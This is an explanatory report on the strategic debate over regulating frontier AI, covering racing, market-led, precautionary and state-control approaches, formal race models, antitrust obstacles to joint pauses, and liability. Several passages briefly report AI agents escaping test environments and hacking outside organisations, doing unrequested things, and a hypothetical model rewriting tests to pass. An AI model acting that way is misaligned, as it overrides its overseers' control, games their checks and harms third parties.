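# Strategic arguments for and against precautionary regulation of frontier AI

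## Four ways for a government to handle frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them. These models are computer programs that have learned from very large amounts of data to write, reason, code and operate other software. The leading developers are the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with Chinese companies such as DeepSeek some months behind. A government can handle frontier models in four broad ways. It can race to have them first, leave their safety to markets, regulate them before they do serious damage, or take charge of their development itself.

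As of December 2026, frontier models do much of the work that skilled people do at a computer. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that they write most of the code at the major AI companies, though four years earlier they could barely write a coherent line, and he mentions similar gains in biology, mathematics, finance and law. METR, an organization that measures AI abilities, reported in November 2026 that public models could finish, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. The models still fail at plenty of ordinary paid work. Anthropic reported in November that its best public model did an acceptable job on 41 percent of the real freelance projects that testers gave it.

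A law on frontier AI has to define which models count as frontier, and people disagree about how to do so. Amodei would draw the line by compute, the computing power that goes into training and running a model. Compute suits regulators because chips and data centers are bulky and countable, so an inspector can ask how many chips a company ran, and for how long, before anyone has tested the model. But better training methods get the same ability out of less compute, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated. The US government uses ability instead. Under an executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the line with a classified test of hacking skill. A commentator at Just Security, a legal affairs site, dismissed the term "frontier models" as tech jargon with a "sketchy origin story".

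### The four approaches

Racing is a policy of developing AI as fast as possible to get ahead of rivals. AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan* recounts that President Trump signed an order on January 23, 2025 giving officials 180 days to write a plan. The administration released it on July 23 (AI Law Wiki; Ford 2025, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*). The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* opens by declaring that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Its measures include cutting regulation, building power plants and data centers, and tightening controls on chip exports. They also include research into how to understand and control AI systems, so a government can race without neglecting safety. Trump is the most prominent advocate of racing. In September 2026 he worried aloud that the country would end up in "a very bad position" if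 it lost the contest over AI, as Phillips (2026) reported in *Will regulating AI let China get ahead*. The argument for racing assumes that a lead in AI turns into lasting power, and that the winner can control what it has built.

A market-led approach leaves safety to competition, reputation, liability, insurance and voluntary commitments. The clearest recent example is the White House Accord of September 29, 2026, in which the heads of leading AI companies promised internal controls and outside audits that no law requires (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the case for markets in the institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He describes markets as a process of discovery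 in which many firms try many things and customers find out which work. He argues that officials who owned or directed AI companies would have to guess in advance which firms and technical solutions deserve support. Thierer accepts taxes and general regulation that apply to everyone, but objects to government control of AI in particular.

Precautionary regulation consists of binding rules that restrict developing or releasing AI before serious harm has been proven. The strictest American example so far came from an administration that says it opposes regulating AI. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export its two strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, or to give foreign nationals access to them. Both models went offline worldwide for 18 days, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.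 The government believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It gave no evidence or specifics, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, and Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited. California and New York have milder laws that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents.

Amodei goes well beyond disclosure and proposes that the United States regulate frontier models as it does airplanes. Outside experts would have to test every model above a compute threshold, and the government could block or reverse a release if the risk proved unacceptable. That power would cover only four dangers, with protection against political favoritism. Amodei runs one of the companies that such a law would bind. Readers can take this as a sign of sincerity, or they can be suspicious because large firms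 can afford testing more easily than small ones.

Central state control means government ownership or direction of frontier AI development, in full or in part. China exercises partial control. Its leading AI companies remain private, but developers must register their models, state bodies allocate compute and place large orders, and the Communist Party has its own channels into the firms. The Cairo Review's commentator expects Beijing not to seize the companies, since a seized company could lose its best researchers and slow down. In the United States, the journalist Spencer Ackerman has called for full nationalization. His *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction that nobody should leave "in the hands of oligarchs". Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50 percent public stake in the large AI companies, and Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How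 Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, defend government shareholding for its civic benefits.

### How governments mix them

These labels fit individual measures better than they fit governments. In its order, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Biden administration set out to lead the world in AI and also required developers of powerful models to report their safety-test results. The Trump administration has tried or discussed all four approaches. It is racing against China. Its June order, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), disclaims any mandatory licensing, yet ten days later Anthropic needed a license. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on June 26 that, under pressure from the administration,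 it would first offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to government-vetted customers. According to Thierer, officials have also held early talks about taking shares in AI companies.

Critics on the right and left both describe the outcome as de facto licensing. A writer at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation called it a de facto licensing regime in *What Should Be Done* (2026), and the left-leaning Center for American Progress published *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Reporters at Axios, in the newsletter *AI+ Government*, described a "shadow AI policy" that shapes the industry without explicit rules. New York and California are also passing laws on frontier models, while a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily suspend some state AI laws, as the law firm Pillsbury notes.

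Racing foreign rivals while licensing AI at home can be coherent. Amodei recommends mandatory tests for American models and a coalition of democracies that shares chips among its members and denies them to adversaries. A country with a long lead can use some of that time for testing. But the two aims can also conflict. RANE's analysts think that the limits on release threaten to slow American innovation and let Chinese competitors take the foreign market.

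### The harms at issue

Five kinds of harm recur in the dispute, and the evidence for them is uneven. It is most developed for cyberattacks. In 2026 Anthropic judged an earlier Mythos model so good at finding software flaws that it gave access only to selected companies and organizations responsible for critical systems. Amodei writes that the danger from biological weapons "may soon follow". The worry is that a model could supply the practical know-how whose absence now keeps most people from making a dangerous pathogen. He adds that attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in biology, which would make the problem harder to manage than hacking.

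Loss of control is the possibility that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Its usual starting point is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Suppose developers who want working software reward a model when its program passes tests, and the model learns to seek passing results by rewriting the tests. Milder cases are already common. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which AI agents did "things nobody asked for". The host of CFR's *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute* mentions that two OpenAI models got out of their testing environment. Some of these episodes may be plain mistakes, since an unrequested act counts as misalignment only if the system was pursuing an aim.

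Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, could make the other dangers arrive faster. If one generation of models takes twelve months to develop and each generation halves the time its successor needs, the next ones take six months, three months and six weeks, and the whole endless series fits within two years. This no longer holds if some step can't be sped up, such as experiments that have to wait for scarce compute. The Cairo Review's commentator thinks the threshold may be less than a year away, but concedes that nobody has clearly defined it.

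The remaining two harms do not require a malfunction. One is sudden economic disruption. Amodei fears an economy of very fast growth and extreme inequality, in which AI replaces human thinking faster than people can find new work. The other is concentration of power. A government with an automated drone army would not need soldiers who might refuse an unlawful order, and a company with a decisive lead could dominate the state, as the East India Company once did. Regulation can also increase this danger. Analysts at the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warn that an administration that approves models before release can demand concessions from their makers, at first for the public good and later perhaps to control what the models may say.

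Tests before release therefore cover only part of the list. Amodei proposes testing for the dangers of cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He would address unemployment with taxes, wage insurance and income support, and the abuse of power with limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

### Why companies or countries might take too much risk

Externalities explain how sensible people could cause these harms without wanting to. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, so those making the decision ignore it. A company that skips a month of safety testing earns an extra month of revenue. If a criminal then uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss. The same reasoning can count against delay, because outsiders can also benefit from a model's release.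 A model that helps one bank find flaws in its software also protects everyone else who uses that software, but the developer collects only a fraction of what this protection is worth.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each party gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. Suppose two countries each choose between testing their models carefully and rushing. Each scores 4 if it rushes alone, 3 if both test, 2 if both rush and 1 if it tests alone. Rushing raises a country's score from 3 to 4 if the other tests, and from 1 to 2 if the other rushes. So both rush and score 2 each, when they could have scored 3 by testing.

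One of the main disputes is whether the United States and China are in this position, which depends on the scores. If a rushed model would probably escape its builder's control, rushing alone might be worth 2 instead of 4, and a country that expects its rival to be careful would then do best to be careful too. Some people also doubt the usual prediction of how the rival will act. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin says one of the biggest misunderstandings about the two countries' AI is the belief that China will not slow down if America does.

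### Two disagreements that look like one

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on technological risk, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose the pause. The letter, as quoted in American Affairs, described digital minds that "not even their creators" could understand or reliably control. Experts disagreed sharply over the letter, and the laboratories did not pause. Much of the argument failed to separate how likely the harms are from which policy would make them less likely.

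Views differ widely on how likely AI is to threaten humanity's existence. A commentator in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* says the question is not whether those who warn of this are right, "since they are not". Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* treats long-run loss of control over AI as a serious possibility but advises policymakers to spend most of their time on more urgent risks.

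How dangerous people think AI is doesn't reliably predict which policy they support. Amodei and Ackerman both compare AI to weapons that kill on a vast scale, but Amodei wants an aviation-style regulator over private companies, while Ackerman wants the state to own them. RealClearWorld's *Stop the AI Panic* (2026) calls for rigorous testing, external audits and clear standards, much as Amodei does, even though it treats AI's failings as ordinary engineering and governance problems.

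Suppose, for example, that one person puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10 percent but thinks licensing would reduce it by only a tenth because other countries would keep developing frontier AI. Another puts the chance at 2 percent and thinks licensing would halve it. Both expect licensing to lower the risk by one percentage point, so they can reasonably support the same law. A third person also puts the chance at 10 percent but thinks licensing would increase it by letting a reckless rival take the lead.

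Judging how likely the harms are takes different evidence from judging whether a policy would work. Tests of models and records of incidents can change an estimate of how likely the harms are, but they reveal little about whether China would match a slowdown, whether courts would make AI companies pay for damage, or whether a regulator could stay independent. *Is the AI existential threat real* (2026), by scholars at the Brookings Institution, treats whether regulation could prevent the threat as a separate question.

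### Chronology

- March 22, 2023: the Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter.
- October 30, 2023: President Biden signs the executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
- August 1, 2024: the European Union's AI Act enters into force.
- January 23, 2025: President Trump signs Executive Order 14179, which calls for an AI action plan.
- July 23, 2025: the White House releases *America's AI Action Plan*.
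- September 29, 2025: California's governor signs SB 53, the state's disclosure law for frontier AI.
- June 2, 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, on frontier models and cybersecurity.
- June 12, 2026: the Commerce Department requires a license for Mythos 5 and Fable 5.
- June 26, 2026: OpenAI confirms the limited release of GPT-5.6.
- June 30, 2026: Anthropic announces the end of the controls on its models, as Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported.
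- Early August 2026: the administration reportedly completes its voluntary framework for frontier models and keeps the text private.
- September 29, 2026: Trump and AI company leaders sign the White House Accord.
- November 19, 2026: a US rule takes effect that requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.
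- Early December 2026: Sanders calls AI a national emergency in the Senate and again urges a pause, according to Newsweek.

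## How competition between AI companies wears down safety

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer can only test or rush. Real companies decide how much care to take and when to release a system, and researchers have modeled both decisions. In all of these models, competition can push companies to take more risk than they would like. The models differ on when this happens, and one of them implies that regulation would sometimes do harm.

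### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

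A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e (enmity) is how much the team minds a rival winning. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, teams differ widely in capability, so skill mostly decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

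Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the cut brings a gain of εse/μ. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting while the gain exceeds the cost. They stop when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

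s = min(1, μ/(ne)).

Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula. With μ = 1 and enmity e = 0.8, two teams choose a safety level of s = 1/1.6 = 0.625, so the chance of disaster is 37.5 percent. Five teams choose s = 1/4 = 0.25, which raises it to 75 percent. Each of the five can then expect a payoff of 0.09, compared with 0.36 if they all took full precautions. Halving enmity to e = 0.4 makes the race much safer, with two teams choosing complete safety and five choosing s = 0.5.

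The race becomes more dangerous when the teams know more. The table gives the chance of disaster for the same μ and e, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 37.5% | 75% |
| Only its own capability | 63% | 80% |
| Everyone's capability | 59% | 79% |

A team that learns it is weak knows it will seldom win. Low safety will therefore seldom harm it, and it improves the team's chances of winning. Stronger teams expect this and cut their own precautions to stay ahead. With two teams, even one with the highest possible capability chooses a safety level of 0.56, less than the 0.625 it would choose without knowing its own capability.

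When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the runner-up. A leader that is ahead by 0.2 can set its safety level no higher than 0.25 without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it. At 0.25, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety level to 0.05 to win, and winning with so little safety is worth no more to it than letting the leader win.

This is awkward for AI policy, since public tests constantly rank the companies' models. But the harm here comes from knowledge of capability, and a law can require companies to disclose their precautions without ranking their models. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement. They think encouraging teams to merge would usually reduce the danger.

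The model has a single finish line, while AI companies release new systems every few months. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts every team equally. A company that expected to suffer more than its rivals from its own accident would take more care.

### When regulation helps and when it does harm

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when a race needs a regulator. In its model, companies advance through a series of development steps toward a large prize. A careful company pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. A reckless one saves that cost and moves at a higher speed v, but with probability p it suffers a setback that wipes out its gains. Companies tend to imitate their most successful rivals.

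In a short race, the prize far outweighs anything the companies earn along the way. If everyone is reckless, prizes arrive v times as fast, but each company keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − p. Recklessness is therefore better for the companies as a group if v(1 − p) > 1, or p < 1 − 1/v.

Whether caution spreads by imitation requires a separate calculation. A careful company gets half the prize against a careful rival and nothing against a reckless one. A reckless company gets the whole prize against a careful rival and half against a reckless one. Adding the two cases together, the reckless company gets three times as much as the careful one, and gets it v times as fast. So caution spreads only if 3v(1 − p) < 1, which means p > 1 − 1/(3v).

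Suppose that recklessness makes a company 50 percent faster (v = 1.5). Regulation helps if the chance of a setback is between 33 and 78 percent, because the companies would do better if all were careful, but imitation makes them all reckless. Above 78 percent, regulation changes nothing because companies are already careful. Below 33 percent, it does harm because the gains from speed outweigh the setbacks.

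The 33 percent threshold is too high, however, because Han and colleagues measure welfare by the competitors' average payoff, and frontier AI could also hurt people outside the race. If each setback harmed outsiders as much as it harmed the company, the same calculation would make regulation worthwhile above about 17 percent.

In a long race, by contrast, where the prize is distant and companies live off what they earn at each step, careful companies usually win, and under some conditions they are more cautious than is good for the group. It isn't clear whether frontier AI is a long race or a short one. Companies already earn a lot from each generation of models, which suggests a long race. But *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a $30 trillion potential market, and a prize of that size makes the race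 look more like a short one.

### The rush to release

A company can also take too much risk by releasing a model too soon. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, treats release as a preemption game, in which each player wants to move just before the other. Two companies' models get better and safer the longer they work on them, but whoever releases first takes the larger share of the market, say 70 percent. If both plan to release on the same day, each expects half the market, and either can get 70 percent by releasing a day earlier. The other then has a reason to release even earlier. This continues until the model is so unfinished that taking 70 percent of the market now is worth no more than taking 30 percent later with a better model.

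In Qi's numerical example, this happens at time 0.38 (in arbitrary units), when the model has reached about 32 percent of its possible quality. A company without rivals would wait until 2.40, and a planner who also counted the harm to outsiders would wait until 2.64. Fear of coming second therefore causes far more of the haste in this example than ignoring harm to outsiders does.

Companies release their models earlier when they have more competitors. A minimum quality standard can delay release to the best date, according to Qi, but a fixed waiting period can backfire. If companies have to freeze their models when the waiting period starts, they race to start it and end up releasing worse models.

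Qi assumes that better models do less harm. This is reasonable for harm caused by bugs, but not for harm caused by dangerous abilities. More months of development would probably have made Anthropic's Mythos model even better at hacking.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which competitors race no matter how bad the potential catastrophe is, provided the winner gains a large enough advantage. The catastrophe would hit all of them, so a company that expects a rival to cause it anyway does not protect itself by staying out of the race.

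### What companies did in 2025 and 2026

Some recent events fit these models well. Qi recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "Code Red" in December 2025 after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important tests, and moved staff and money from other products to speed up OpenAI's response. Industry sources said that models were released without much "holding time" and that managers overruled employees who asked for delays. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, explained that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on.

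These accounts are good evidence that competition moved release dates, but they don't show how much testing companies skipped or whether the models did more damage as a result. In Qi's example of the preemption game, a company whose rival releases at 0.38 earns about 0.21 by waiting until 2.40 and only 0.15 by releasing at the same moment, so the releases should be far apart. This weakens Qi's claim that the game predicts exactly what happened in November 2025, when xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released leading models within about a week.

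Companies have also shown restraint despite competition. Anthropic voluntarily limited the release of Mythos, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). Altman said that OpenAI had to pause model training after its agents escaped a test and hacked into outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In both cases the danger was concrete and could have harmed the company itself, and those are the conditions under which Han and colleagues would expect restraint without regulation. Limiting a release also sets a company back less than it seems to, because the company can keep a model from customers while it builds the next one.

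### Why companies say they cannot slow down alone

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", that asks the US government to back an international system for slowing AI development. According to Axios, the signatories acknowledge that no company can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes two reasons Anthropic has given against pausing alone. Anthropic argues that a lone pause would change which company leads without giving society a way to decide what should happen next, and that it might let the least cautious developers catch up, which "could leave everyone less safe".

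Both reasons have some force, but they also suit a company that would rather not stop. Nothing prevents a leading company from slowing down at any time, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) observes, and the prospect of record stock offerings is part of what holds the companies back. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader can take more precautions the larger its lead. So a company that is six months ahead can slow down alone, spend some of those months on safety and still finish first, though it can't make its rivals do the same.

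### The antitrust obstacle

Companies could respond by agreeing to slow down together, but they would risk violating American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. A few kinds are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop making and releasing products.

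Felstead explains that the legal risk depends on how a pause is designed. He considers a proposal by researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which, if a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models until someone has fixed the problem. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is harder to defend. A formal pact between the companies carries the most legal risk. A pause needs firm commitments, inspections and penalties to work, but a plaintiff would use these to prove an illegal agreement.

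Companies that agree to limit competition may break antitrust law even if their aim is safety. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from bidding competitively, arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the Sherman Act's basic policy. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks, but a company that relied on such leniency could face years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

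On September 18, 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over an alleged agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint that consists almost entirely of public statements. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman replied that OpenAI would not wait for one, and OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, but they present the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the antitrust risk.

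David Sacks rejected an antitrust waiver outright. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he told the companies to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He argued that they could agree not to build superintelligence if they did not want to, and that product liability and market pressure already disciplined them. Sacks had left his White House post in March, and although he still chairs the president's council of science advisers, his refusal has no legal force.

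Serving officials were similarly skeptical. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation and antitrust exemptions together. In October the administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Outside the government, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

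The suspicion is reasonable even if the companies are sincere, because a slowdown pact would spare them the cost of outdoing one another while customers waited longer for better products. The usual remedy is more competition, but in Qi's race model, companies release earlier as their number grows, and in Armstrong's, teams usually take more risk when there are more of them. Breaking up AI developers or adding new ones could therefore lower prices but increase the danger.

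Some lawyers think antitrust law is a smaller obstacle to cooperation on safety than the companies suggest. Evan Miller of the law firm V&E says in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves companies several ways to work together on safety. Most of the antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many would welcome guidance from the antitrust agencies. One warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

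Felstead points out that a law requiring every frontier developer to stop at a certain level of danger would remove most of the problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. This is one of the better arguments for binding rules over voluntary ones. But it assumes that Congress can write such a law in time, and Felstead sees no sign of one coming soon.

### The race to the top

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can also make companies safer, through what he calls the race to the top. In his account, a careful company shows that responsible practices are possible, and market-like forces then push its rivals to copy them. For example, when someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, other companies almost always take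 more interest in the practice. He says that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

The best evidence for this concerns embedded evaluators, outside safety inspectors with continuing, employee-like access to an AI company. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to accepting them whether or not anyone else did. According to ABC News, Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow. No law required either company to accept the evaluators.

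Amodei concedes that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real". He also admits that his strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI safety, thinks this is a bad tradeoff. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one to superintelligence and one to a standard of safety that he considers "woefully inadequate". He also suspects that some job candidates praise Anthropic's safety practices to fit in, which would give other companies a false idea of what recruits care about. Still, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he credits the company with taking bold stands to its own substantial disadvantage.

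Karpf agrees with Amodei that there is a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He observes that Amodei, who proposes slowing the race, is currently in the lead.

The race to the top probably goes further on safety practices that burden a company less. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily afford to accept inspectors, and recruits and reporters can easily see whether it has done so. A pause could lose it the lead. OpenAI said within days that it would accept inspectors too, but Anthropic had already dropped its own promise to pause under competitive pressure. In the essay that announced the inspectors, Amodei also called on governments to make other frontier companies accept them, so he is not relying on example alone.

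## Relying on markets, liability and voluntary commitments

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, thinks AI companies have enough reason to be careful without a pact or a new law. In September 2026, days after Amodei called for a slower pace, Zuckerberg (2026) wrote on X that "people won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them". (An agent is an AI system that carries out whole tasks, such as making purchases or writing and running code.) He expects trust to become one of the main differences between companies' agents, so a company that neglects alignment will lose customers. He added that companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm.

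In the race models, precautions slow a company down, but Zuckerberg sees them as a selling point. If he is right, competition makes AI safer. A bank that lets an AI agent move money has a stronger motive than any official to find out whether the agent obeys instructions. The bank can test several products and drop a bad one within days, while a legislature may need years to change a rule.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, made a similar case that day at a conference in San Francisco. "We don't need any new laws," he told the audience (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). Huang thinks a company that finds its product unsafe should pause and fix it, and that companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). He called the choice between speed and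 safety a false one. Nvidia sells chips to AI companies, so a slowdown would probably reduce its sales.

Zuckerberg's main evidence is that Meta delayed Muse, its new AI agent, for several months to work on safety and security, without asking its rivals to do the same. This is Meta's own account, but the delay is plausible because Muse's users would be among the first to suffer from its security flaws and could easily switch to a competitor.

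### What customers can't check

The argument is weaker for harm to people other than the user. A criminal who wants to shut down a hospital's computers is also a customer, and wants an agent that does exactly what it is told. Zuckerberg's agents would be aligned with their users, but that would not protect the hospital.

Customers also have trouble noticing rare faults. Suppose an agent does something disastrous once in ten million tasks. A business that gives it 10,000 tasks a year has a 0.1 percent chance of seeing the fault that year, so it has little reason to switch. If customers run a billion tasks in total, they can expect about 100 disasters. The market would react once the first few became known, which is good enough if each disaster is small and people can recover from it.

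Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, writes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed that models got outside their test environments. Customers could not have prevented these incidents by choosing another product, because the incidents happened before there was anything to buy. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is correct, the commercial incentive to be careful was too weak in that case.

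### How liability makes a company pay

Tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, is supposed to fill this gap by letting people who never dealt with a company make it pay for harming them. Suppose that an AI agent has a 4 percent chance each year of wiping hospital records and causing $500 million of damage. Another $5 million of testing would halve the chance. The testing would save hospitals an average of $10 million a year, but a company that never has to compensate them would get nothing in return for its $5 million.

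Now suppose the hospitals can sue. In an ordinary negligence case, they have to prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable precautions, that this failure caused the damage, and how much they lost. If they succeed, the company pays the $500 million. A company that expects this will count the hospitals' losses as its own, and $5 million of testing that saves $10 million becomes a good investment. Judge Learned Hand expressed the standard as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which a defendant is negligent if B < PL, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss.

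Under negligence, the company is not liable once it has done the testing, and the hospitals bear the remaining risk, which costs them $10 million a year on average. Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful, so it also gives the company a reason to invent better precautions or keep the agent away from hospitals. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability for the most dangerous AI development, much as courts already apply it to blasting with explosives.

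Liability is a weaker deterrent if victims often can't prove their case. If only half of the hospitals could show which agent wiped their records, the testing would save the company just $5 million, the same as it costs. Proof is especially hard with AI because attackers hide which model they used and even developers often can't explain why a model did something.

Lawsuits seem to have influenced AI companies when the harm was local and the victim easy to identify. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. That autumn the company stopped letting minors hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle with her and several other families. Regulators and journalists were also putting pressure on the company, so the lawsuits were only part of the reason it changed.

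### Damage larger than the company

A company can't lose more than it has. Suppose that a company worth $1 trillion faces a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion. But the company's owners can lose at most their $1 trillion, so their own expected loss is $10 billion, and they take into account only a tenth of the expected damage. The table shows how this share changes with the size of the disaster if its chance stays at 1 percent.

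| Damage | Expected loss to everyone | Expected loss to the company | Share the company weighs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | 100% |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $10 billion | 100% |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $10 billion | 10% |
| $100 trillion | $1,000 billion | $10 billion | 1% |

Suppose the company could halve the chance of the $10 trillion disaster by spending $20 billion. This would save the world $50 billion on average but the company only $5 billion, so a company that cared only about money would refuse. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 paper by Steven Shavell.

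A value of $1 trillion is realistic for a frontier AI company. Basu cites reports that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion and that Anthropic had laid out a path to more than $2 trillion. But much of this value is expected future profit, which could vanish after a disaster, and victims would then collect far less than $1 trillion. In the worst case, the disaster would also destroy the courts, and victims could not sue at all.

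How much this matters depends on how likely such disasters are. Dina (2026) reports in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that Huang told CBS the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 is zero. Someone who agrees, and who also thinks trillion-dollar accidents are very unlikely, can reasonably rely on ordinary liability. But liability falls short whenever the damage exceeds what the company is worth, and for a small company one bad cyberattack could be enough.

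### Punitive damages and compulsory insurance

Weil proposes to close the gap by charging companies for near misses. Suppose a model breaks into a company's computers and does $50 million of damage, and the same fault could have led it to shut down a national power grid. Ordinary damages would be $50 million. Weil would let the court add punitive damages for the much larger disaster the model's developer risked, even if nobody there acted with malice.

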